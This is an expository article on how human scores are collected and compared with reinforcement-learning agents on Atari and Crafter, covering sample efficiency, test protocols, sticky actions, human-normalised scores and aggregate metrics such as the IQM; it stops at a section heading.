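# Comparing human players with reinforcement-learning agents on game benchmarks, and what the gap on Crafter says about sample efficiency

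## What a human score on a game benchmark can and cannot tell you

A game benchmark is a video game, or a fixed set of games, on which researchers score game-playing programs under common rules so that laboratories can compare results. The best known is a set of 57 games for an old Atari console. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a single survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive.

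Papers on these benchmarks often print a human score beside the program's, which gives readers a sense of scale. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that its program scored 52.7 points in Atari Boxing. Few readers would know how good that is without learning that a human player scored 12.1 and random button-pressing earns 0.1. But readers put the human score to different uses, and it suits some better than others. Judging which uses it suits requires some knowledge of how these programs learn and what it means for one to learn fast.

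### How an agent learns a game

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, which here is a game. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the game then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. In Crafter, the observation is a small colour image of the ground around the player, with the inventory underneath. The 17 actions include moving, sleeping and making a pickaxe. The player receives a reward of +1 the first time in each game that it completes any one of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health regained or lost.

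Researchers usually measure an agent's experience in environment steps, each made up of one action and the game's response to it. Atari agents normally repeat each chosen action for four video frames, a practice called frame skip, so 100,000 steps cover 400,000 frames.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore stress in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent is told how much reward an action brought but never which action would have been best in the long run. It has to find that out by trial and error, so much of its early experience is bad play.

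An episode is one full game, which ends with death, completion or a time limit (10,000 steps in Crafter). The return is the total reward in an episode. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes it as the sum R₁ + R₂ + R₃ and so on up to the last step, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected value of that sum. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so one high return may be due to a lucky map. Researchers therefore estimate the expected return by averaging over many episodes.

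Playing without skill rarely gives a score of zero, so researchers measure a random-play baseline by letting a program choose its actions at random. Hafner's random player averaged a return of 2.1 on Crafter, where the maximum is 22, largely because some achievements require almost no skill. It earned the one for waking up after sleep in 93.6% of its episodes and collected a sapling in half of them. An agent with a return of 2 may well have learned nothing. One exploration method in the same experiments, which trained without any reward from the game, had a return of 0.7. Atari papers usually report a human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0 and the human player at 1.

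An agent's score also depends on how long it has practised, so researchers set a step budget, the number of environment steps an agent may use for training before they score it. Crafter's standard budget is one million. Hafner caps it because he argues that a larger budget would turn the benchmark into a comparison of computing resources. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, supports this concern, finding that the most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion within about five years. At 60 frames a second, that is an increase from 38.6 days of play to 47.6 years.

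A learning curve plots an agent's performance against the number of steps so far, and a final score is one point on it. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), the curve shows how quickly the agent learns, how high its performance gets, how stable its play is and whether more data would probably help.

### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how good an agent becomes for a given amount of experience in the environment. Researchers measure it in two ways. They can fix the number of steps and compare how well agents perform, or fix a level of performance and compare how many steps agents need to reach it. Dorner uses the second measure and defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. Kaelbling and colleagues described both measures in a much older survey and noted the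 drawback that someone has to choose the number of steps or the level of performance that counts as good enough.

Two invented agents, Sprinter and Plodder, illustrate how much that choice matters. The highest possible return in their game is 100.

| Steps so far | 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter's return | 30 | 40 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 48 |
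| Plodder's return | 5 | 12 | 40 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

With a budget of one million steps, Plodder beats Sprinter, 63 to 48. But Sprinter reaches a return of 40 in 200,000 steps and Plodder takes 500,000, so by Dorner's formula Sprinter is two and a half times as efficient. Both results are correct. They differ because the learning curves cross a little after 600,000 steps, and the ranking depends on which side of the crossing is measured. With a budget of 200,000 steps, Sprinter would win the fixed-budget comparison too, 40 to 12. With a required return of 60, Plodder would win the fixed-score comparison, because it gets there after 900,000 steps and Sprinter levels off well below 60. If one agent's curve were above the other's throughout, that agent would win at every budget and reach every return at least as soon.

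Now suppose the required level is a human player's score, as it often is. If the human scored 40, Sprinter is the more efficient agent. If the human scored 60, only Plodder reaches human level. Which agent looks like the better learner therefore depends on the human's skill, although nobody has measured how the human learned.

A third way to summarise a learning curve is to average it over all of training. Sprinter leads on this measure too, with about 41 against Plodder's 35 (assuming both start from zero and joining the points with straight lines), despite finishing 15 points lower. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this average as a common choice but warns that it hides the shape of the curve. It also notes that the field has no agreed definition of learning speed. Crafter's official score is similar to this average in that it counts every training episode,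 including the early ones when the agent played poorly.

Both main measures are used on Atari. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* fixed the budget at two hours of game data. Its agent had a mean human-normalised score of 1.90 and a median of 1.16, and it beat the human player in 14 of 26 games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) instead fixed the level of performance, requiring the agent to outscore the human benchmark in all 57 games. Its agent did this in 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for an earlier agent. An agent can score well on the two-hour test despite doing badly on a few games, but those games would make it fail the second test.

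Dorner argues for fixing the score because the result is easy to interpret. An agent that needs twice as many samples to reach the same score is half as efficient, whereas twice the points need not mean twice the skill, and an extra point may be far harder to earn in one game than in another. However, an agent that never reaches the threshold gets no number, and another may cross it by chance long before it has learned a sensible way to play. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* raises this second problem and suggests requiring, say, three consecutive results above the threshold. A fixed sample budget gives every agent a number, which is probably a large part of its appeal for a benchmark table.

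### One number, three questions

People ask at least three questions about the human score in a results table, and each needs different evidence: whether anyone can do the task at all, how well a player performs after all the practice the study allowed, and how quickly the player acquired the skill.

A single human success shows that a task is possible, whatever the average human score. Hafner recorded 100 Crafter episodes by five human experts, and in five of those episodes the player unlocked all 22 achievements, so a person can complete the game. If no expert had managed it, a better player still might have.

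A human reference score, the human figure that an agent's score is compared with, measures how well people play once they have learned the game. Crafter's five experts had the game's instructions and several hours of practice, and they scored 50.5% on the benchmark's own scale. That score describes those five people after that much preparation, and beginners would presumably have scored lower.

Measuring how fast a person learns a game requires their scores from first contact onwards and a count of the steps in between. Hafner reports no scores from the hours of practice. The scoreboard on Crafter's page at PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists the human result under external knowledge, with "life experience" as the source, and gives 0 for interaction with the game. The experts had practised for hours, so that zero cannot be a count of the steps they took to learn.

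The usual comparison, then, is between a practised human's final performance and an agent's performance after a capped number of steps. The difference shows how much better one plays than the other at those two points, but does not by itself show that one learned faster.

Researchers take that further step fairly often, and Atari encourages it because agents and human testers get similar playing time. A popular version of the benchmark allows agents 100,000 steps per game, or a little under two hours of play, and the human testers had roughly two hours to learn each game. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore treats the limit as "a baseline of human sample-efficiency". In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) report surpassing "human efficiency" on two games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) has "human-level efficiency" in its subtitle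 because its agent's typical score across 26 games matched the human one at this budget. It also says that no agent had yet reached human level on all 26 without far more data. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still describes two hours as about what a person needs to become reasonably good.

Matching the hours is better than comparing a person with an agent that has played for 47 years, but it still gives only one point on the human learning curve. If a tester reached her final score after ten minutes and then plateaued for the rest of the two hours, an agent that needed the full two hours to get the same score would look like her equal, despite learning twelve times more slowly. If she was still improving when the session ended, her score depends partly on the session's length, and a third hour would have raised the score that every agent is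 compared with.

On Crafter, not even the hours of play match between humans and agents. If the experts' "several hours" means five, a person would have to press about 55 keys a second to get through the agents' budget of a million steps. The experts surely used far fewer steps than that, but nobody recorded how many. The score also doesn't separate what the experts learned in the game from what they already knew, such as that trees yield wood and that zombies are best avoided.

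Other experiments measure the speed of learning more directly by testing people who are new to a game. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PlayTrain*, gave 20 people 100 seconds on each of eight games, then measured how much experience an agent needed to match their average score. Agents needed one million steps in the one-button game Flappy Bird and 81 million in a platform game, and in two games neither of the two training methods matched the human average. This is the fixed-score measure with a beginner's score as the level, and it tells us more about the agents' learning than about the people's, because it doesn't show how much people improved within the 100 seconds. *Reason to Play* (2026) measured both people and agents in both ways, recording how many steps a player took to win a level for the first time and how far the player had got after a given number of steps. *Experience-Sensitive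 Game Learning* (2026) studied how people and language models improve over a few repeated games. It left out trained reinforcement-learning agents on the ground that comparing them with such learners needs a different experimental protocol.

### The order of work

Comparing a human player with an agent takes five steps, and their order matters because an error in an early step affects the later ones.

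The researcher first decides who plays and how much practice they get, and should record the practice, since nobody can reconstruct a learning curve afterwards. The researcher then normalises the scores by putting them on a scale with a known floor and a known human mark, so that they can compare gaps across games. The comparison between human and agent should use the same measure for both, and a step count for each wherever one exists. If a gap remains, the researcher has to find out why. Slow learning is one possible cause, and a head start in prior knowledge is another. Finally, the report has to describe the conditions under which both players got their scores, in enough detail for a reader to see whether the gap concerns how well they play or how fast they learned.

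## Collecting a human reference score

The best-known human scores on Atari games come from one professional games tester. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) presented the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. To show how well it played, the researchers had the tester play the same games.

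The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 scored episodes of at most five minutes each. The human reference score is the average over those episodes. The tester and the agent used the same emulator, a program that imitates the old console. For the tester, it ran at the console's normal 60 frames a second. The tester could not pause, save or reload a game, and played without sound because the agent had none.

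This adds up to as much as 180 hours of play, which probably explains why there was only one tester. The agent trained for about 38 days of game time on each game, then played 30 episodes under the same five-minute limit. Mnih and colleagues called its play comparable to the tester's if its human-normalised score was at least 75%, which it was in 29 games.

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues soon reused these scores. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), they trained a version of DQN on many machines at once and compared it with the human scores on the same 49 games. The usual set later grew to 57 games, so at least eight human scores must come from other sessions, which the original 2015 description of practice and episode length doesn't cover.

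Published human scores differ even for the original games. In Boxing, the tester averaged 4.3 points, but *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* compares its agent's 52.7 with a human score of 12.1. The agent's lead over random play is about 4.4 times the human's if the human score is 12.1, and 12.5 times if it is 4.3. Anyone who copies a human score from a results table should find out which session it came from.

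### Who plays

Whether a program plays better than people can depend on which people it plays against. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, describe how OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2 beat a semi-professional team in 2018, whose players were in the 99th percentile of skill, and then lost to professionals at that year's biggest tournament. A later version beat the world champions in April 2019.

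Novices suit studies of how people learn, because researchers can watch them from their first game. They are a poor reference for skill, because many will score about as low as random play while a few do very well, so the average describes hardly any of them. Practised players score more consistently and are the best choice for most results tables, provided that the researchers report how much practice they had. Professionals are harder to beat, so a win against them means more, but there are few of them and their skill may come from years spent on other games. A record holder's score shows what a person can reach but very little about typical play.

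*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics put a great deal of effort into doubting the machine's performance and very little into examining how researchers select and score the humans. One result is "anthropofabulation", the paper's term for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. Listing a professional's score in a column headed "human" encourages this mistake.

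For *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) recorded members of the public instead of hiring one professional. They put an Atari emulator on a website, let anyone play five games, and kept 2,367 episodes, about 45 hours of play. They also compared their players' scores with those from demonstrations that Hester and colleagues had recorded to teach an agent by example. The table shows both sets of scores beside the tester's averages and random-play scores, which come from Nair and colleagues.

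| Game | Random play, average | Professional tester, average | Website players, worst to best | Hester's demonstrations, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 5 to 3,355 | none |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 25 to 41,425 | 80,700 to 99,450 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 10 to 29,311 | 31,781 to 55,021 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 100 to 67,150 | 8,409 to 32,420 |
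| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 100 to 27,900 | 32,300 to 34,900 |

An average over 20 short games will naturally be lower than the best of several hundred, but in Q*bert even the worst of Hester's demonstrations scored six times the tester's average. Longer games may account for part of that difference. Still, the choice of human matters a great deal here. DQN averaged 10,596 in Q*bert, which is 78% of the way from random play to the tester's score, and therefore "comparable" by the 75% rule, but only 13% of the way to the worst demonstration.

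A crowd covers a range of skill that a single tester cannot, but the players select themselves and their experience is unknown. Kurin and colleagues labelled the bottom half of episodes by final score "novice" and the top 5% "expert", so a strong player who dies early in one episode counts as a novice for that episode. To report how novices play, researchers have to ask people about their experience before they start.

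### How many people

With one player, nobody can tell how much of the score is due to the game and how much to the person. Playing more episodes doesn't solve this. Suppose that players' true averages in some game differ from one another with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that any one player's score varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 40. If n players each play m episodes, the standard error of the group's average is

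√(30²/n + 40²/(n × m)).

With 20 scored episodes in total, the standard error is 31 points for one player, 16 for five players with four episodes each, and 11 for 20 players with one episode each. With a single player, the first term, the variance between players, stays at 30² however many episodes that player plays.

But every additional player needs practice too. At two hours each, 20 players would need 40 hours of practice for a single game, and nearly 2,000 for 49 games. With a fixed budget, researchers have to choose between many games and many people. Mnih and colleagues wanted to show that one method worked across many games, so it made sense to spend the hours on games. As a result, the human score for each game reflects only one person's play.

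This problem also occurs outside games. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes an image-recognition result that a widely read AI report cited as better than human, although the human score came from a single annotator. Some newer game studies recruit more people, such as *PlayTrain*, which used 20 beginners.

### Practice, instructions and pay

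A fixed practice time, such as two hours, is easy to repeat and report. But two hours may be plenty for Freeway, where the player moves a chicken across a road, and far too little for Montezuma's Revenge, a maze of rooms full of traps. Alternatively, people can practise until their scores stop rising. This measures settled skill better, but nobody can predict how long the sessions will take.

A researcher who keeps the scores in order can tell when a player had too little practice, because the later scores will be better than the earlier ones. Mnih and colleagues published only averages, so nobody can run this check on their tester. The same goes for Crafter's five experts.

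If the study compares scores, the instructions should tell players that the score is what counts. Agents on Atari learn to maximise the score, but a person may instead try to clear a level or see the next room. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that an agent can pile up points by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal of the game.

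Researchers also have to decide whether to tell players how to earn points. Telling them makes sense in a study of skill but spoils a study of learning, because the agent has to discover the same facts by trial and error. Mnih and colleagues don't report what instructions their tester had.

When instructions are bad, some people never work out the controls or the goal, and their scores tend to cluster at or near the random-play score. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to catch this before the main one. The pilot also helps to set pay. In their own experiment, they paid for each completed task and used the pilot's completion times to set a rate of roughly 15 dollars an hour.

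Paying people per game rewards them for dying quickly. Hourly pay removes that incentive but gives them no reason to try hard. A bonus that rises with the player's average score best matches the agent's training objective. A prize for the single best score would be worse, because it rewards risky play that usually fails.

Kurin and colleagues mention no payment and relied on people's wish to play. Two progress bars on the website compared the player with the best human and with DQN, which also made it clear that points were the goal. But volunteers leave when they get bored, and the website also saved unfinished games. The average recording is 68 seconds long. Some of the low scores must therefore come from people who closed the browser tab, and those scores don't measure how well they could play.

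### How long an episode may last

A time limit keeps a study affordable, since a strong player can keep some Atari games going for a very long time. It also caps the score, which matters most for the players who survive longest.

Nair and colleagues scored their players in two ways. The first followed the 2015 protocol, with a five-minute limit. For the second, which they call human starts, they took 100 positions in each game from a professional's play and let the agent continue from each one. They counted only the points the agent earned itself and allowed 30 minutes, including the time the professional had needed to reach the position. The table gives average scores for both methods.

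| Game | Human, 5-minute games | Human, human starts | DQN, 5-minute games | DQN, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,775 | 14,961 | 6,846 | 8,672 |
| Asteroids | 13,157 | 36,517 | 1,629 | 697 |
| Assault | 1,496 | 629 | 3,359 | 3,332 |

In Beam Rider, DQN beats the human tester in five-minute games but reaches only 57% of the human level in the longer ones. DQN's score rose by about a quarter, while the tester's rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, most likely because the five-minute limit had cut off games in which the tester was still doing well.

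Assault doesn't fit the simple explanation, because the human score there fell by more than half. The starting positions changed along with the time limit, and the table can't separate the two effects. Nair and colleagues explain how they started the agents and the random player, but not how the professional earned the second set of scores.

A researcher can check whether a time limit distorts the human score by counting how many human episodes reach it. The limit is harmless if hardly any do, but if most do, the score measures how fast people collect points and is a poor measure of how long they can stay alive.

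The human and the agent also need to be scored using the same definition of an episode. Mnih and colleagues ended the agent's training episodes whenever it lost a life, but scored it on whole games. If they had scored it one life at a time, its scores would not have been comparable with the human tester's, which came from full games.

### What to record

Kurin and colleagues stored only the starting state of each game and the player's inputs. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting state always produce the same game. They replayed each game later to recover every frame, action and reward.

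The emulator's memory was not fully set up in the first few frames, which could produce absurdly high scores, so they set the rewards in those frames to zero. The method could not handle games like Breakout and Pong, which need a rotating paddle controller, because the controller's noisy signal is almost impossible to repeat exactly. They also deleted every playthrough with a final score of zero, to remove people who had opened the page and done nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge that rule probably removed real attempts too, because a beginner who falls into the first pit scores zero. Random play also scores zero there, and so did DQN. The lowest score left in the data is 100, so an average over these playthroughs would overstate how well beginners play.

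A record of inputs lets other people recompute the reference score in ways the original researchers didn't think of. They can apply a shorter time limit, drop the warm-up games or count how many steps a player took to reach a given score. This only works if the record also identifies each player and gives the order of that player's games, including practice. Some datasets record more than inputs. *Atari-HEAD* (2019), for example, combines demonstrations with eye tracking. Cowley and colleagues suggest asking people how demanding they found the task and what equipment they used, which helps to explain odd results.

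### What the player perceives and how fast it can act

Even a well-run study can produce a human score that is wrong to compare with an agent's, because the agent played under different conditions. The clearest case is an agent that receives a description of the game instead of the picture. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents got the health of every unit in view as a list of numbers, while a person has to click on the units one at a time. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent could at first see everything its units could see across the whole map at once, and it beat two professionals in private matches. For a live match, DeepMind made it move a camera as people do, and it lost to one of the two. That was only one match, but DeepMind clearly thought the difference was worth removing.

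On Atari, both the human tester and the agent play from the screen, and Mnih and colleagues considered their sensory input equal. It was fairly close, though the tester saw a colour picture while the agent received its last four frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The agent also had a small advantage, because some Atari objects appear only in every other frame and its software merged neighbouring frames to remove the flicker.

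Timing is less equal. The human tester was not allowed to pause, so the game kept running while they reacted. On the standard Atari platform, the emulator waits for the agent to choose each action, so the agent could spend a full minute on one decision without losing any game time.

Frame skip limits the agent to about 15 choices a second, which is still faster than the ten or so times a second that Mnih and colleagues estimate a person can press the fire button. They made their random player choose at that human speed so that it wouldn't have an unrealistic advantage. When they let the random player choose 60 times a second instead, DQN's normalised score changed by more than 5% in only six games.

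Frame skip also affects how experience is counted. Kurin and colleagues recorded people without it, so converting their frame counts to agent steps means dividing by four.

### Random starts and sticky actions

Because the Atari emulator is deterministic, an agent can in principle get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* tested this with a program called the Brute, which records the sequences it has tried and repeats the best one with occasional random changes. The Brute averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, about twice DQN's score in the same experiment. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

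People can't repeat a sequence of inputs with exact timing, since nobody presses a button on the same frame every time. Human play therefore varies naturally, so the agent's games need some artificial variation before the two scores are comparable.

Mnih and colleagues used no-op starts, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of frames so that each game begins from a slightly different state. But the game remains deterministic from then on, and in Freeway the wait has no effect at all. The human starts of Nair and colleagues are a tougher test, because the agent has to carry on from positions it may never have seen. In Wizard of Wor, the professional's score barely changed between the two conditions, from 4,757 to 4,556. DQN's fell from 3,393 to 246, which is worse than random play, so much of its apparent skill seems to have depended on the opening of the game.

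Human starts have drawbacks too. The researcher has to choose the positions, and scores from different positions are hard to compare. An agent that starts near the end of a game of Pong can't score the full 21 points, even if it plays perfectly.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* therefore proposed sticky actions. On every frame there is a probability ς that the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action:

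- with probability 1 − ς, the emulator carries out the new action
- with probability ς, it carries out the action from the frame before

With sticky actions, the environment repeats the agent's previous action with probability ς, and the recommended value is ς = 0.25. The Brute's average score in Space Invaders fell from 1,432 to 148 under this rule, the same as random play in Nair and colleagues' table. DQN's went from 673 to 687, so it had not been relying on memorised sequences there. The agent can still choose a new action while an old one is being repeated. This matters in games like Q*bert, where one hop in the wrong direction loses a life and a fixed delay would do much more harm.

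Sticky actions soon became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a reinforcement-learning software package, has them on by default. In its tests, they usually lowered scores but left the stronger of two agents ahead. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the same 25% chance of repeating the previous action. It also gave its agents all 18 joystick actions in every game, including those that do nothing in that game.

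Sticky actions add too little delay to prevent inhuman reaction speeds, although Canaan and colleagues suggest otherwise. They delay a new action by ς/(1 − ς) frames on average, which is a third of a frame for ς = 0.25, or about six thousandths of a second. OpenAI gave its Dota 2 agents a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, which is roughly human and equals 12 Atari frames. Sticky actions would produce a delay that long about once in 17 million tries. A researcher who wants human reaction times has to build in a delay, and even that may not be enough. Canaan and colleagues cite an AI researcher, Mike Cook, who thought that OpenAI's agents interrupted spells in ways no person could, despite the 200-millisecond reaction time.

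The tester's scores date from 2015 and sticky actions from 2017, so an agent that trains and plays with sticky actions is playing a slightly harder game than the tester did. An average delay of a third of a frame would probably make little difference to a person, but measuring human scores under the new rule would require recording new games.

### Does a low score mean a lack of skill?

Conditions like these can hide what a player is able to do. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) addresses this with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show that knowledge.

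Firestone's examples come from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in the air, so they do expect things to fall, and they probably drop toys because their hands are clumsy. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who picked up some words but never mastered the grammar. Removing the physical obstacle eliminated the difference from human adults for the babies but not for Nim.

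Firestone recommends that researchers put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on the human, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Muting the game for a human tester is an example of the second option. The article's examples mostly involve image recognition, but the reasoning also applies to games.

After two hours of practice, the professional tester averaged 17,298 on Video Pinball, while random play earned 16,257. With human starts the professional did worse than random play, and Nair and colleagues left the game out of their main chart for that reason. One of Kurin and colleagues' volunteers scored 67,150, so people can do far better. The short practice, the time limit or the tester's own weakness at pinball may have held the score down. Only one person played under those conditions, so we can't tell which from the data.

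Montezuma's Revenge looks more like Nim's case. The tester averaged 4,367 there and DQN scored zero. Human starts put the agent partway into a professional's game, so we can check whether it failed only because the opening is hard. From those starts, DQN scored 50, compared with 4,182 for the human and 25 for random play, which is decent evidence that the agent had not learned the game.

### What would make a comparison fair?

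Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest between a person and a program can be unfair. Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock down a wall of bricks, is a good test because DQN averaged 401 points and the human tester averaged 32.

| Kind of fairness | The tester | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Colour picture at 60 frames a second | Last four frames, shrunk and grey |
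| Output | Human hands and human reaction time | A choice every fourth frame, with immediate effect |
| Experience | About 2 hours of practice | About 38 days of game time |
| Knowledge from others | Not reported | The number of actions and of lives left |
| Computing power | A brain | 12 to 14 days on a graphics processor |
| Psychology | Can get tired, bored or nervous | None of these |
| Common sense | Familiar with balls, bats and walls | None |

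Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial system that is essentially a flesh-and-blood human. They are probably right, but that conclusion doesn't help someone who has to design a study.

The list is more useful for working out which side each difference favours. In Breakout the agent won with about 450 times as much practice as the human and almost no reaction time, so its win shows little more than that the trained program scores more points. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent had the same advantages and still lost, so they can't explain its defeat. The human's common sense might, since a person recognises a key and a ladder on sight.

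Cowley and colleagues treat comparing humans with machines as a problem of experimental design. They ask researchers to consider how human and machine abilities differ, give both the same trials, and follow good practice from psychology, which includes recruiting a reasonable number of participants from outside the research team, having an ethics board review the study, and reporting a measure of spread with the results.

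They show this in an experiment on learning a new category from one example. They used meaningless computer-generated objects so that people couldn't rely on a lifetime of visual experience, and showed blurred reminder pictures so that the result wouldn't depend on memory. Attention checks helped screen out careless participants, leaving 134. On the easier trials, people recognised the new category 95.8% of the time, about as often as the categories they had seen five times. The algorithm scored 92.7% on the familiar categories and 54.4% on the new one.

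No such control is possible for an existing Atari game, where people will always recognise a car or a ladder. The advice on matched trials and on spread still applies, and Freeway shows why. DQN averaged 30.3 there and the tester 29.6, which puts DQN at 102% on the human scale. The trials were unusually well matched, because no-op starts make no difference in this game and both players faced the same traffic. But Mnih and colleagues give a standard deviation for the agent's 30 episodes and only an average for the tester's 20 or so. Without knowing how much that one person's score varied, we can't tell from a 0.7-point lead which of them was the better player.

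## Turning game scores into human-normalised numbers

Atari games keep score on very different scales. Nobody can score more than 100 in Boxing, while an ordinary game of Crazy Climber brings in tens of thousands of points, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect the games that hand out the most points. The human-normalised score gets round this by rescaling each game separately:

human-normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

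Random play comes out at 0 and the human player at 1. Some papers multiply by 100 and report percentages.

In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called ITC on 26 games for 100,000 steps each. ITC uses its experience to learn a world model, a simulator of the game in which it can practise without using up real steps. When it predicts the next frame, it copies pieces of the previous one where it can, which stops objects in the simulator from vanishing or doubling. Three of ITC's results illustrate how the formula behaves.

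| Game | Random play | Human | ITC | Human minus random | ITC, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 91.9 | 12.0 | 7.65 |
| Crazy Climber | 10,780.5 | 35,829.4 | 95,114.2 | 25,048.9 | 3.37 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 727.4 | 6,899.9 | 0.07 |

For Boxing, the human-normalised score is (91.9 − 0.1) / (12.1 − 0.1) = 7.65. The formula subtracts the random-play score so that a program that has learned nothing gets 0. In Crazy Climber, pressing buttons at random earns 30% of the human score, so without the subtraction such a program would get 0.30.

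The denominator for Boxing is small because the human scored only 12 points more than random play. Each extra point therefore adds 0.08 to an agent's human-normalised score, and a perfect 100 comes to 8.3. For Skiing, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives a random score of −17,098, a human score of −4,337 and a best possible score of −3,272, so a perfect run comes to only 1.08. The normalised score for perfect play is almost eight times as high in Boxing as in Skiing.

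The formula stops giving meaningful scores when the human barely beats random play. In Video Pinball the professional tester beat random play by only 1,041 points, so the volunteer who scored 67,150 would get a normalised score of 49. With human starts the tester did worse than random play, which makes the denominator negative and gives better agents lower normalised scores. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the absolute value of the difference, which corrects the sign, but the size of the result still means very little.

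Researchers rarely measure the human and random scores themselves. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the fixed values for the same 26 games and credits them to Mnih and colleagues. But it gives a human score of 6,952 for Ms. Pac-Man, while Mnih and colleagues' tester averaged 15,693. Random scores also vary: *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) gives 16,492 for random play in Atlantis instead of the usual 12,850. With a human score of 29,028, this reduces the denominator (human minus random) by more than a fifth. Because the values differ between papers, each paper should list the ones it used.

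### Four ways to combine the games

A normalised score covers one game, and a benchmark needs a single figure for all of them. Four are in common use.

Across the three games in the table, the mean normalised score is 3.70 and the median is 3.37. Both suggest an agent more than three times as good as a person, although it plays Alien barely better than chance.

The optimality gap is the agent's average shortfall from a human-normalised score of 1, so lower is better. A score of 0.4 is a shortfall of 0.6, and a score of 1 or more is a shortfall of zero. For the three games the gap is 0.31, all of it from Alien. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend this measure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* for cases where the goal is to reach 1 and higher scores don't matter.

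"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean (IQM). An agent usually trains several times on each game, and each run gives a score. The IQM pools the scores from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. ITC trained five times on each of 26 games, so its IQM is the average of roughly the middle 65 of 130 scores.

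Kim and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters. All five agents in the table learn a world model.

| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.124 | 0.485 | 0.487 | 0.510 | 9 |
| STORM | 1.222 | 0.425 | 0.561 | 0.472 | 9 |
| DIAMOND | 1.459 | 0.373 | 0.641 | 0.480 | 11 |
| Simulus | 1.645 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.412 | 13 |
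| ITC | 1.616 | 0.978 | 1.092 | 0.376 | 13 |

Among the top three rows, DIAMOND has the best mean, followed by STORM and then DreamerV3. Their order by median is the reverse, and STORM has the best optimality gap. Further down, Simulus has a better mean and median than ITC, but ITC has the better IQM and optimality gap.

Breakout accounts for the disagreement over the mean. Simulus scored 148.9 there and ITC 75.4, which become human-normalised scores of 5.11 and 2.56 because the denominator is small. Without Breakout, ITC would have the higher mean, 1.58 to 1.51. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, name Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that are fairly easy for agents and inflate the mean. Those three games make up 35% of ITC's total human-normalised score across all 26 games.

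The mean is also the measure most sensitive to a bad human score. Using the 2015 tester's Boxing score of 4.3 instead of 12.1 would raise ITC's normalised score in that game from 7.65 to 21.9 and its mean over the 26 games from 1.62 to 2.16. The median and the optimality gap would not change.

The median has the opposite weakness, because it ignores almost all of the scores. ITC's median is the midpoint between Kung-Fu Master (0.88) and Freeway (1.08), and it would not change if the agent played at random level in all twelve games below Kung-Fu Master. The IQM uses about half of the runs, which makes it a better guide to general performance, but it leaves out an agent's worst games. The optimality gap is the most relevant of the four for a claim about human level across a whole benchmark, because a very high score in Boxing cannot make up for failure elsewhere.

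### How much of a score is luck?

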